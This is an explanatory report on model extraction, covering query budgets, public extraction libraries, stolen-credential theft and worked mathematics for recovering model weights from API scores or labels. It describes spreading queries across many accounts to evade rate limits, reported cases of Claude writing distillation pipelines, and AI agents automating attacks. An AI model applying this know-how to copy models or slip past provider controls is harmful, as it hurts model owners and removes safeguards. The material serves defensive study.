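# Misuse of Model-Extraction Tools and Weakly Protected Commercial AI Services

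## What model extraction is and what it requires

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by using its outputs. Someone sends the original, called the target model, many inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to train or calculate a copy that behaves like it. Academic research on model extraction, sometimes called "model stealing", began with small statistical models. By 2026 the practice had become a national policy issue because US developers were accusing foreign competitors of copying large language models with millions of queries.

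### Queries, answers and products

Most commercial models stay on their owner's servers. A customer's software sends requests to the model and receives results through an application programming interface (API). Each input, such as a loan applicant's details, a photograph or a written prompt, is called a query, and the result is called the answer. Services differ a good deal in how much information they include in the answer. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank the possible outputs of models that sort inputs into classes, from least to most detailed. The least detailed output is only the most likely label ("spam"). The next adds a confidence score, a number for how strongly the model favours that label. Then come scores for the top few labels, scores for all of them, and finally the raw values from which the model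 computes the scores. A language model returns text, and some services add log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

Many people query models without using an API. A spam filter runs a model inside an email product, and anyone who sends a message to an account they control can see which folder it lands in. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) calls this an indirect query. The product converts the message into features, such as word counts, by a method the sender may not know, and then applies the model. In a direct query, the sender supplies the features. Indirect access is harder to exploit, but a product's owner may not think of the product as exposing a model.

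### What sets extraction apart from a break-in and from ordinary distillation

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights or parameters. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes direct model theft, which is stealing that file, from model extraction, in which someone who has only the model's answers builds a model that would have given the same ones. In the case described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), the operators obtained the model's hidden reasoning by manipulating their interactions with it, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. Securing the servers does little to prevent this, because the company sells the model's answers.

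In its older, narrower sense, model extraction covers only a model's behaviour and parameters. Zhao, Gong and Li (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, also count the recovery of training data and hidden prompts as extraction.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguished acceptable from unacceptable uses in its *Issue Brief* (February 2026). It describes authorized distillation as taking place within one company, or under a permissive licence for an open model, and says the developer may also have access to the teacher's internal activations. In adversarial distillation, by its account, developers usually have only the outputs,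 often obtained through covert or indirect access, and often breach the owner's terms of use. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the US signals-intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies, also call the technique itself legitimate and useful, in a joint advisory that accuses Chinese developers of abusing it to copy American models.

So permission separates legitimate extraction from misuse, but a single query doesn't show whether the user has it. The Forum acknowledges that every method it describes also has benign uses. A request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes variations on one such request arriving tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. The purpose was clear only from that pattern. The companies that set the terms of use are also the ones whose models others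 copy.

### Three aims: accuracy, fidelity and the parameters

What counts as a successful copy depends on what the attacker wants it for. Write *f* for the target model and *g* for the copy. Jagielski and colleagues define three goals, here from the easiest to the hardest:

- **Task accuracy.** The copy should give the right answer as often as possible. The measure is the probability that *g(x)* = *y*, where *x* is an input from the real task and *y* is its true label.
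- **Fidelity.** The copy should give the target's answer, right or wrong. The measure is the probability that *g(x)* = *f(x)* over some chosen set of inputs.
- **Functional equivalence.** The copy should match the target on every possible input, so that *g(x)* = *f(x)* for all *x*.

Recovering the parameters belongs with the third. An attacker who sees only a model's answers cannot determine the exact weights of a typical neural network, because many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of multiplying everything entering one neuron by a positive number and dividing everything leaving it by the same number, which changes no output. At best, the attacker can recover one of the many networks that behave identically to the original, which for most purposes is just as good.

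The first two goals, accuracy and fidelity, sound alike, but a copy can achieve one without the other. Suppose the target is a spam filter that classifies 90 of 100 test emails correctly. Copy A classifies all 100 correctly, so its accuracy is 100%, but its fidelity is only 90% because it disagrees with the target on the ten emails the target got wrong. Copy B gives the same verdict as the target on every email, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 90%. A third copy might also have 90% accuracy but get ten different emails wrong. It would then agree with the target on only 80 emails, though anyone comparing just the two accuracy figures would think it was a perfect replica.

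The same thing happens with language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared six extraction methods, each with 1,000 queries. Model Leeching came close to the best accuracy but had the lowest fidelity, and the method whose text most resembled the target's was not the most accurate. Fidelity also depends on the inputs chosen for the comparison. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, notes that a copy of a decision tree (a model that works through a branching series of tests) can agree with the target on ordinary data and still miss whole branches that such data never reach. To account for this, Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement twice, once on realistic inputs and once on inputs drawn evenly from all possible inputs.

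### A tool, access and a query budget

An extraction needs three things. The first is a software tool that chooses the queries, sends them, stores the answers and builds the copy from them. The second is access to the target, either through its API or through an AI-enabled product, which runs the model inside it. Providers use access controls, such as identity, payment and regional checks, to restrict who may use the service.

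The third is a query budget, the number of queries the attacker can make within limits on money, time and risk of detection. The budget needed varies enormously with the target. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression model, little more than a weighted sum of the inputs, from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Their most expensive published run against the provider BigML took 4,013 queries, which cost between 40 cents and 20 dollars at BigML's minimum charges at the time. By contrast, Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges to three campaigns against its Claude models.

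A result therefore means little without the number of queries used to obtain it. *SoK* notes that a single request for an explanation can trigger many internal evaluations of the model, so a study should state whether it counted requests or evaluations.

Providers use rate limits to cap the queries that one account, key or address may send in a given time. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short entry by the US research organisation, rates the attack as relatively easy where there are no access controls or query limits. But an attacker may have many accounts, and *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes how queries can be divided among enough identities that each one looks like an ordinary customer. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of some 670 per account, which many honest customers would exceed. Access control and rate limits thus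 depend on each other, since a cap per account does little if it is easy to open another account.

Security staff share a vocabulary for these steps from *ATLAS* (2020), the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The relevant entries in its July 2026 version correspond to the three requirements as follows.

| Requirement | ATLAS entry | What the entry covers |
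|---|---|---|
| Tool | Obtain Capabilities | Finding existing software, including published research code, and adapting it |
| Tool | Develop Capabilities | Building one's own |
| Access | AI Model Inference API Access | Querying a model through legitimate use of its API |
| Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service | Reaching a model through a product that uses it internally |
| Query budget | Extract AI Model | Querying repeatedly, then training a separate model offline on the answers |

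MITRE marks all five "Realized", above the labels "Demonstrated" and "Feasible". Each label applies to the whole entry, and Obtain Capabilities covers software for any kind of attack on an AI system, so its label is not evidence that criminals are sharing extraction kits. The narrower entry for writing one's own attacks on AI models, under Develop Capabilities, is marked only "Demonstrated". In D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, the pages for *AI-Enabled Product or Service* and *Extract AI Model* repeat the definitions and list no related digital artifacts, which D3FEND uses to link attacks to countermeasures.

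### Why people do it, and who bears the cost

The simplest motive for extracting a model is to avoid paying for each query, since a customer who has a copy can use it without limit. Tramèr and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a service trains a customer's model at a low price and expects to recover the money by charging for later predictions. A customer who extracts the model after training and leaves gets the low price without paying for those predictions.

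A more ambitious use of extraction is to build a rival product. Anthropic says competitors can acquire capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them, and the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory also reports shorter development times and lower training costs. A copier with this goal wants an accurate model and has no reason to preserve the original's mistakes.

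Someone preparing an attack wants a copy that reproduces the target's mistakes. With a faithful copy of a malware detector, an attacker can test disguises offline until one gets past the copy, then use it once against the real product. RAND calls such copies "training ranges". Jagielski and colleagues explain that the more faithful the copy, the more of the inputs that fool it will also fool the target. A copy can also help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

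Model extraction harms different people depending on the target. The owner loses revenue and competitive advantage. If the target filters spam, fraud or malware, the people it protects become more exposed to those threats. If it was trained on health records, extraction can expose information about patients who were not party to the transaction.

Model extraction also raises a concern for the public, because copies may lack the original's safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters and account monitoring. The filters and monitoring run on the provider's side, so a copy trained on the model's answers cannot inherit them. Whether it inherits the trained refusals is an empirical question. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards", which is a claim about the effect of copying itself. In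 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) addressed what competitors choose to do afterwards, stating that developers had in practice released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities.

Independent experiments give the first claim some support. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled three student models on harmless instruction data. Attempts to get harmful answers out of them then succeeded more often than before distillation on most of the safety tests, and in the worst cases almost three times as often. Changing the format of the training text reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety, even though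 it trained the students on a teacher's safe responses to make them safer. The teacher, OpenAI's commercial model o1-mini, was itself vulnerable to 3.1% of the attacks. The paper proposes that the loss occurred partly because distillation magnified such small weaknesses into notable failures in the students.

Both experiments, however, measure how much distillation weakens the safety training a student model already had. A developer can add safety training after distilling, so copying makes missing safeguards more likely but not inevitable.

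### The kinds of evidence

Catalogues such as ATLAS establish that a technique exists and give defenders a common name for it, but a maturity label doesn't show how often attackers succeed. Theoretical results are firmer but narrower. For example, a proof that copying certain networks would take an impossibly large number of queries doesn't show that other kinds of networks are hard to copy.

Most of the numbers come from laboratory experiments, in which the researchers generally choose the target, the data and the budget themselves. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) found no agreement on what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to do, and no accepted way to evaluate an attack. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* criticizes ad hoc scripts and incompatible assumptions, and *SoK* avoids ranking methods across papers. Tests of commercial products are more realistic, but they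 can also be partly staged. Tramèr and colleagues attacked real services, but the models they copied were ones they had trained in their own accounts. Such results also become outdated quickly, because a vendor can change its product soon after the test.

Case reports of actual campaigns against language models come largely from the affected companies, which hold the logs and have competitive interests. In its February report, Anthropic lists the kinds of evidence it used, including network addresses and request metadata, and also argues for export controls on chips. Outsiders can assess that argument but not the logs. Studies of the trade in accounts and proxy services (intermediaries that resell access and hide who is asking) can show what is for sale but reveal much less about what buyers do with it. According to Anthropic, one network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers'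 requests.

Many tests of defences assume that all the suspicious queries come from a single client, so they don't show how well the defences work when queries are spread across several clients. Reports from deployed services avoid this problem but can be hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic says early evidence points to a fall of around 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers harvest from Claude, but only Anthropic can see the traffic behind that figure.

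## How attackers obtain or build extraction tools

Attackers can find existing extraction software or write their own. Public evidence about both comes mainly from catalogues of attack techniques and from code repositories.

### The two routes in ATLAS

ATLAS treats obtaining and building tools as separate techniques, Obtain Capabilities and Develop Capabilities. MITRE divides the first into three entries. Adversarial AI Attack Implementations covers working attack code, which researchers often publish so that others can reproduce their results. MITRE warns in this entry that research libraries "can be weaponized" and names CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox. Software Tools covers ordinary programs that attackers put to hostile use, whether or not the programs contain AI. Generative AI, created in March 2025, covers obtaining a generative model to help with an attack.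 The attacker might run an open model privately, bypass the restrictions on a provider's model, or use a model whose safeguards someone has already removed. MITRE's examples of what such a model might produce include phishing messages, deepfakes and malicious commands, but not extraction software.

The relevant entry under Develop Capabilities is Adversarial AI Attacks. An attacker may build on an existing library, turn an idea from a research paper into code, or design an attack for a particular target. Obtaining a tool and developing one therefore overlap. Someone who downloads a library, connects it to a commercial service and rewrites the code that chooses the queries has done both.

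MITRE ATLAS adopted the maturity labels on these entries in September 2025, and its *Updates* (2025) defines them. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise (a mock attack that the system's owner authorizes) or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 edition, MITRE marks obtained attack implementations "Realized" and self-developed attacks "Demonstrated".

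MITRE has since added a filter that lets users sort mature threats from emerging ones. The labels "Realized" and "Demonstrated" don't show that attackers download their tools more often than they write them. A single incident is enough for "Realized", whatever kind of attack it involved, and "Demonstrated" means only that MITRE had not yet credited the entry with a real incident. Anthropic's September 2026 accounts of purpose-built extraction pipelines, discussed below, came out after that edition and appear to describe such incidents.

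MITRE D3FEND's page for *Obtain Capabilities* also lists no artifacts. This makes sense because attackers download or write code on their own machines, which the target's owner cannot monitor.

### What an extraction tool contains

An extraction tool has to obtain queries, send them to the target model, store the answers, train a copy on them and score the copy. Praetorian's *Stealing AI Models Through the API* shows that standard software can do much of this. In this worked example, Praetorian, a consultancy that sells security assessments of AI systems, trained a small classifier to recognize pictures of clothing, treated it as the target, and copied it with common machine-learning packages.

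The source of queries supplies inputs that will draw informative answers. Praetorian used images from a public dataset and ignored the correct labels, because an outsider would not have them for a real target. Other methods generate artificial inputs or choose each new batch based on earlier answers. For a language model, the inputs are prompts, and the attacker has to collect or write enough of them to cover the abilities they want to copy. Most of the research specific to extraction concerns this part, because well-chosen inputs let an attacker learn more from a limited number of queries.

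The client formats each input for the service, sends it and receives the answer. For an ordinary API, it is the same short program that any paying customer would write. If the service strictly limits each account, the client must also manage many accounts, often using separate software to relay access.

The store keeps each input with its answer, and a folder of files or a basic database is enough. Attackers who target language models usually also have to clean the raw transcripts to turn them into usable training examples.

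The attacker then trains the copy. Praetorian's copy had a simpler design than the target, and the training software repeatedly adjusted it to bring its confidence scores closer to the target's. This is ordinary distillation, done with the same packages developers use on their own models.

Scoring compares the finished copy with the target on test inputs. After 1,000 queries, Praetorian's copy was right on 80.1% of test pictures and agreed with the target on 80.8%, which is its fidelity. Measuring fidelity uses up part of an attacker's query budget, because it also requires the target's answers to the test inputs.

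Only the choice of queries, and sometimes the client that sends them, is specific to extraction. Anyone who trains models is likely to have the other tools, so possessing them is not proof of extraction. The target's owner sees only the client's traffic, because the storage, the training and most of the scoring happen elsewhere. MITRE notes that this kind of offline preparation is difficult to mitigate.

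### Public libraries with extraction routines

Several public libraries package these parts for testing. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) surveyed eleven libraries for testing the security, privacy and fairness of models, and found the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) the most comprehensive on security. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, IBM started the project and donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI branch. ART's documentation describes it as a way for developers and researchers to evaluate and defend models against four kinds of threat, including extraction.

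The *art.attacks.extraction* page of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) describes three extraction routines. Copycat CNN sends the user's inputs to the target and trains a copy on the labels it returns. Knockoff Nets works in much the same way but can choose inputs adaptively, for example by favouring those that the target answers with most certainty. Its documentation is written for targets that return the raw values behind their confidence scores, and a cautious service would withhold those values. Functionally Equivalent Extraction, which implements a method from a 2019 paper by Jagielski and colleagues, calculates the target's parameters directly instead of training a copy. It handles only one simple type of two-layer network.

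These routines automate the querying and the training or calculation. The user must still supply the inputs, connect the target to the library and, for the two training methods, provide an untrained model to become the copy. ART returns the copy without scoring it. A separate testing library, documented on pepr's *ART Extraction Attacks* page, wraps Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets and reports the copy's accuracy overall and for each class.

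Development of ART had slowed but not stopped by 2026. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page, which tracks downloads, lists the latest version as 1.20.1, from July 2025. OpenTrain, a site that checks whether research code still runs, found in June 2026 that the code had last changed in December 2025. Recent work has had little to do with extraction. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* notes list two additions, a robustness score and support for newer object-detection models. ART also has a security flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that one component of every version up to 1.20.1 loads model files unsafely. A tester who uses it to open a malicious file could be attacked.

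PrivacyRaven covers more of the process with less effort from the user. Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest* (2020) introduced it as a suite for simulating privacy attacks. Its author built it during an internship at the security company. It simulates an attacker who sees only the target's output labels. Extraction has three phases: synthesis, which assembles inputs from public data, population statistics or deliberately misleading examples; training, which fits a first copy; and optional retraining, which selects a better subset of the data and trains again. Users can combine an input generator from one research paper with a selection method from another. The library then reports the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target. It therefore handles four of the five parts of an extraction tool, and the user writes a short function for the fifth, the connection to the target.

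Trail of Bits said that each attack in *PrivacyRaven* took fewer than 15 lines of code and that users did not need an extensive background in machine learning or security. The company's project page now lists the tool as "on hiatus", and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to July 2023.

Newer libraries now do parts of the job. Waheed and colleagues built Amulet to test whether defending against one risk worsens another, for example whether protecting training data makes a model easier to fool. The library covers eight risks, including extraction, and provides fingerprinting and watermarking, two ways for an owner to recognize a stolen copy. When they extended it to a language model, they added a poisoning attack, which corrupts training data, and a defence against it, but no method for extracting language models. LabRAI's *PyGIP* page presents PyGIP as a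 library of both attacks and defences. It is devoted to extraction, but only from graph neural networks, which work on linked data such as social networks or molecules.

Besides the libraries, attackers can use code from many individual papers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) comes with a public list that links papers to their code, which makes the code easy to find. Much of it is rarely maintained or used. Marich, a program that queries a private model with public data, had one "star" (a user's bookmark) on the code-hosting site GitHub when Ecosyste.ms recorded it, and its last change was in October 2023. Some code targets commercial products. Proof Pudding, for example, was written to copy an email filter.

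The other two libraries that MITRE names are mainly for attacks using adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), not for copying models. Ecosyste.ms describes CleverHans as a library for measuring how easily such examples can fool a system, and Foolbox as a toolbox for creating them. Foolbox has had no release for more than two years, and its last recorded code change was in April 2024. Both would be useful to someone who already had a faithful copy of a model and wanted to practise on it.

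Of the three libraries in MITRE's warning, only ART has extraction as one of its main purposes, and its extraction routines are for classifiers. A company that wanted to copy a language model's programming skill would get very little from any of them.

### Taking the file instead of copying the answers

Some "model extraction" tools don't query the model. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson studied the machine learning operations (MLOps) platforms that companies use to train, store and deploy their models. Both work for X-Force Red, IBM's team of authorized attackers, which released a program called MLOKit alongside the research. MLOKit works with three MLOps platforms: Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI, and BigML.

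MLOKit starts with a stolen credential. It checks that the credential works, lists the projects, datasets and models the credential gives access to, and downloads them. In one of Hawkins and Thompson's scenarios, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login. In another, someone has left a BigML access key in public source code. They call the final step model extraction, but in this report's terms it is direct model theft, because the attacker downloads the model file itself.

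Both query-based extraction and stolen keys have worked against BigML. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 4,013 queries to reconstruct models from BigML's answers. An attacker with a stolen key can export the original model, without managing a query budget or training and scoring a copy. Rate limits on predictions and less detailed answers might have hindered Tramèr and colleagues, but they don't prevent this kind of theft. The relevant defences are the ones used for any sensitive company file: careful handling of credentials, narrow permissions, and alerts when someone exports a model. Hawkins and Thompson found a lack of public rules for detecting this kind of misuse.

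An incident report that mentions "model extraction" may refer to either a query campaign or a stolen password, and a company that mistakes one for the other will spend money on the wrong defenses.

### AI models as toolmakers

An attacker with working extraction code must still choose suitable inputs, a design for the copy and dozens of training settings. In *AttackPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could make those choices. One agent decides which attacks are possible and others carry them out, each following written guidance on decisions that usually need an expert. The team gave the agents starter scripts for extraction and three other attacks, along with datasets and model designs, and tested them on 20 image-recognition services it had built.

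The system completed every attack on every service when it used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On average, a run took about 27 steps and cost about 63 cents in model fees. In extraction attacks, its copies were on average 2.8% more accurate than a human expert's.

The test conditions favoured the agents. The target services returned full confidence scores, and the available datasets included the unused halves of the collections the targets had trained on. The human expert ran an existing testing package, ML-Doctor, with its default settings and did not tune each attack, so "expert" here means competent routine work. Wu and colleagues also tried an older, general-purpose research agent with the same scripts, data and models, and it completed only 26.3% of the tasks. This comparison is more telling because both systems had working attack code and differed in the guidance on how to use it.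 Code alone was not enough to make the older agent a successful attacker, though stronger models will presumably need less guidance.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports the same kind of help in real campaigns. It says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and then to launch and monitor training runs, and that the pipeline's data included conversations with Claude that SenseTime had bought from outside vendors.

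According to Anthropic, Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude at a later stage of the process, to clean reasoning traces it had already captured from Claude so that it could train its own GLM models on them. Zhipu also had Claude judge model outputs, filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. Anthropic attributes more than three million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu and says that most served to clean the harvested material. If so, the supporting work in a large campaign can generate far more traffic than the number of answers the copier wants to keep would suggest. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, reportedly had Claude do similar work, including inventing both sides of conversations between a developer and a model.

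This account rests on logs that outsiders cannot inspect, and it is bound to be partial because Anthropic could see this toolmaking only when the companies used Claude. If SenseTime had written its pipeline with an open model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no record of it. If one accepts Anthropic's attribution, the reports are good evidence that AI models now help build extraction tools, but they can't show how common the practice is. They also don't show that the help was decisive, since SenseTime and Zhipu employ engineers who could have written such software themselves. A small group without such engineers would gain more from the help, and the AttackPilot experiment better reflects that group's situation.

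### The argument over publishing tools

People who release attack tools usually say that defenders need them. Trail of Bits argued in 2020 that engineers had no proper way to test their models for privacy leaks, and hoped that PrivacyRaven would lead to better defences. Hawkins and Thompson released MLOKit to raise awareness and let security teams rehearse an attack, and published advice on configuration and detection with it. Wu and colleagues want auditors, regulators and small providers to be able to assess a service without hiring a specialist. Researchers also benefit, because they can compare defences properly only if they test them against the same attacks, which is easier with a shared library than with a separate script for every paper.

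One objection to these tools is that they help attackers as much as defenders. A tool that requires fewer than 15 lines of code saves both the same work. AttackPilot needs only the ability to query a service and a basic description of its task, inputs and outputs, which Wu and colleagues say most potential users would have. These requirements make it as convenient for a thief as for an outside auditor. AI agents can also use published scripts, as they did in that experiment.

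Whether publishing an attack tool is justified depends largely on how much it adds to what attackers could already do. The extraction libraries seem to add little. Most of their parts are generic, their methods were already in published papers, and they don't provide what a campaign against a language model most needs, which is a large supply of prompts and accounts that the provider won't shut down. They are more useful to an unskilled attacker targeting a small image classifier, but the classifier's owner can run the same test first. On balance, publishing them looks justified. The case for releasing MLOKit is less clear. It is useful as soon as an attacker has a stolen credential, and IBM's team released it when, by the team's own account, public detection rules were lacking. However, an attacker with that credential could use the platforms' normal export functions anyway, and the accompanying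 guidance gave defenders steps they could take.

The existence of extraction code is weak evidence that anyone has misused it. pepy.tech counted 27,716 downloads of ART in the 30 days before its mid-2026 reading, but that figure includes downloads by automated software tests, and three of the four subjects ART covers are unrelated to extraction. The count also doesn't show who ran which routine or whether they owned the target model.

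Criminals and spies use public software in other kinds of attack. Anthropic describes a French-speaking operator who used TruffleHog, a program that developers use to find passwords left in code, to scan 1.8 million Android apps, and a Russian espionage group that used a public library for automating WhatsApp to export victims' conversations. Investigators observed both tools in use. Anthropic's accounts of model extraction instead describe purpose-built pipelines and don't mention ART or PrivacyRaven. Such pipelines are unlikely to appear in public repositories, because a company that copies a rival's model has good reason to keep its software private.

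## What theory says each answer reveals about a model

Each answer from a target model narrows down what its parameters could be, by an amount that depends on the answer's form. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. A confidence score with 16 significant digits, which Amazon's prediction service returned in 2016, can carry about 53 bits. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on hosted models, lists several things that users of language-model services may be able to observe, depending on the service, including text, the top few log-probabilities, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) and response times. For some kinds of model, mathematics shows exactly what an attacker can calculate from such answers and roughly how many queries the calculation takes.

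### Solving for the weights of a logistic regression

A logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. With *d* features *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*_d), weights *w* and bias *b*, the score is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·x* + *b*)), where *w·x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d.

Taking the log-odds of the score, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), undoes the squeezing and gives exactly *w·x* + *b*. The attacker chose *x* and can calculate the log-odds from the answer, so each answer gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns (the *d* weights and the bias). Finding them all takes *d* + 1 such equations, provided none can be derived from the others.

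Suppose the target is a logistic regression with two features, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. An attacker who knows only the model type and the number of features sends three queries.

| Query | Exact score | Log-odds | Score to one decimal | Log-odds from the rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

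With both features at zero, only the bias is left, so *b* = 0.5. The second query adds the first weight to the bias, so *w*₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The third adds the second weight to the bias, so *w*₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and the attacker now has all three of the model's parameters.

If the service rounds its scores to one decimal, the same arithmetic gives a bias of about 0.41 and weights of about 1.79 and −0.81. These values are off by between 10 and 20 percent, but the copy's decision boundary, *x*₂ = 2.2*x*₁ + 0.5, is close to the target's, *x*₂ = 2*x*₁ + 0.5. If both features are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the two models disagree on only about 1.5% of inputs. More queries would reduce the error, since rounding errors from different inputs partly cancel. Rounding protects the model most where its scores are close to 0 or 1, because a score that rounds to 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds and gives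 no usable equation.

### The 2016 attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues first tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on their own computers. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input tested. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data.

The method extends to models that choose among several classes. These models have a set of weights for each class, and each answer contains a score for each class, so one query produces several equations. The equations are no longer linear, but standard training software can solve them numerically. The same approach works for a small neural network, though it takes more queries. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries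 raised that to 99.96%.

Amazon's live service posed an extra difficulty because it transformed the inputs before applying the model. By default it sorted each numerical feature into bins, such as age bands, and gave each bin its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bins by varying one feature at a time and watching for the score to change. Amazon also accepted queries with missing features and treated them as zeros, which let the researchers write equations with a single unknown. Extracting a model of census records took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost 15 cents. The 650-query model mentioned earlier recognized handwritten digits and had binning switched off. It had ten classes with 65 parameters each, so the attack used one query per parameter. Both copies matched their targets on all tested inputs.

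BigML's models were decision trees, which have no weights to solve for. Every input that reaches the same endpoint of a tree, called a leaf, gets the same answer. BigML returned a confidence score with each prediction, and the pair was often unique to one leaf, so Tramèr and colleagues used it to identify leaves. They mapped the tree's branches by changing one feature at a time and noting when the pair changed. This method took 1,722 queries on a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves. A second method used incomplete queries, which BigML answered from partway down the tree, and took only 1,150. Incomplete queries also made it possible for the 4,013-query run to copy a tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct pairs. Without them, the copy agreed with the target on just 92% of test inputs.

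These attacks are strong evidence of what the interfaces of 2016 revealed. The researchers were copying their own models, so the attacks don't show whether BigML or Amazon would have noticed a stranger copying a paying customer's model.

Extraction also reduced the number of queries needed for an attack on privacy. An earlier method could reconstruct recognizable faces from a face-recognition model's scores, but it needed about 800,000 queries to recover all 40 people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to extract the model, then reconstructed the faces from their copy without querying the target again. The pictures looked the same as those made with the original model.

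### When the service returns only labels

The obvious response is to stop returning scores. In the worked example, a service that returned only "yes" for scores above 0.5 and "no" otherwise would answer the three queries with "yes", "yes" and "no". Countless models would give the same answers.

But an attacker can look for the points where the answer changes. The answer is yes at (0, 0) and changes to no when the first feature is lowered to −0.25. Repeatedly halving the interval locates that point to within a thousandth in about ten queries. Raising the second feature from zero instead changes the answer to no at 0.5. The log-odds are zero at both points, which gives *w*₁ = 4*b* and *w*₂ = −2*b*. The attacker learns the weights in proportion to the bias, using about 20 queries instead of three, but can't learn the bias itself from the labels, because doubling all three parameters would leave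 every label unchanged. The copy therefore reproduces the labels but not the scores, and the labels are usually enough for someone trying to get past a fraud filter.

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published this line-search method in 2005. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their logistic regressions, it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. They also trained a copy on the labels and then queried the points where its predictions were least certain, which took 827 queries on average to match the target on more than 99% of inputs. For models with several classes, extraction from labels alone took about 100 times as many queries as extraction from scores, up to 65,000 for the digit model.

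Small neural networks were harder to copy. It took an average of 108,200 queries per model to produce copies that agreed with the originals on 99.2% of realistic inputs and 98.2% of uniformly drawn ones, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that this would cost less than paying for predictions. Withholding scores made extraction more expensive but not impossible, and whether the added expense deters anyone depends on what the copy is worth.

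Rounded scores reveal less than full scores but more than labels. In the same experiments, rounding to four or five decimals did not protect multi-class regressions at all, and BigML was already rounding to five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than the attack that used labels. Rounding protected decision trees more, because it made different leaves look alike. Rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack on most of the classification trees.

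### Neural networks with kinks

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, as a logistic regression does, and then applies a fixed function to it. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network's output is therefore made of flat pieces, and its slope changes where some neuron's weighted sum crosses zero.

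The network *f(x)* = 3 · max(0, 2*x* − 1) has one input and one neuron. Its output is zero up to *x* = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. The position of the kink shows that the neuron's bias is −0.5 times its incoming weight. The change in slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, 2 × 3 = 6. The output doesn't show whether those weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, because the two versions differ only by the harmless rescaling described earlier.

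With more inputs, the attacker finds a point where one neuron is about to switch and measures the change in slope along each input. The other neurons keep a constant slope there, so the change comes from that neuron alone and gives the ratios between its incoming weights. After doing this for every neuron in the first layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's output and start on the next.

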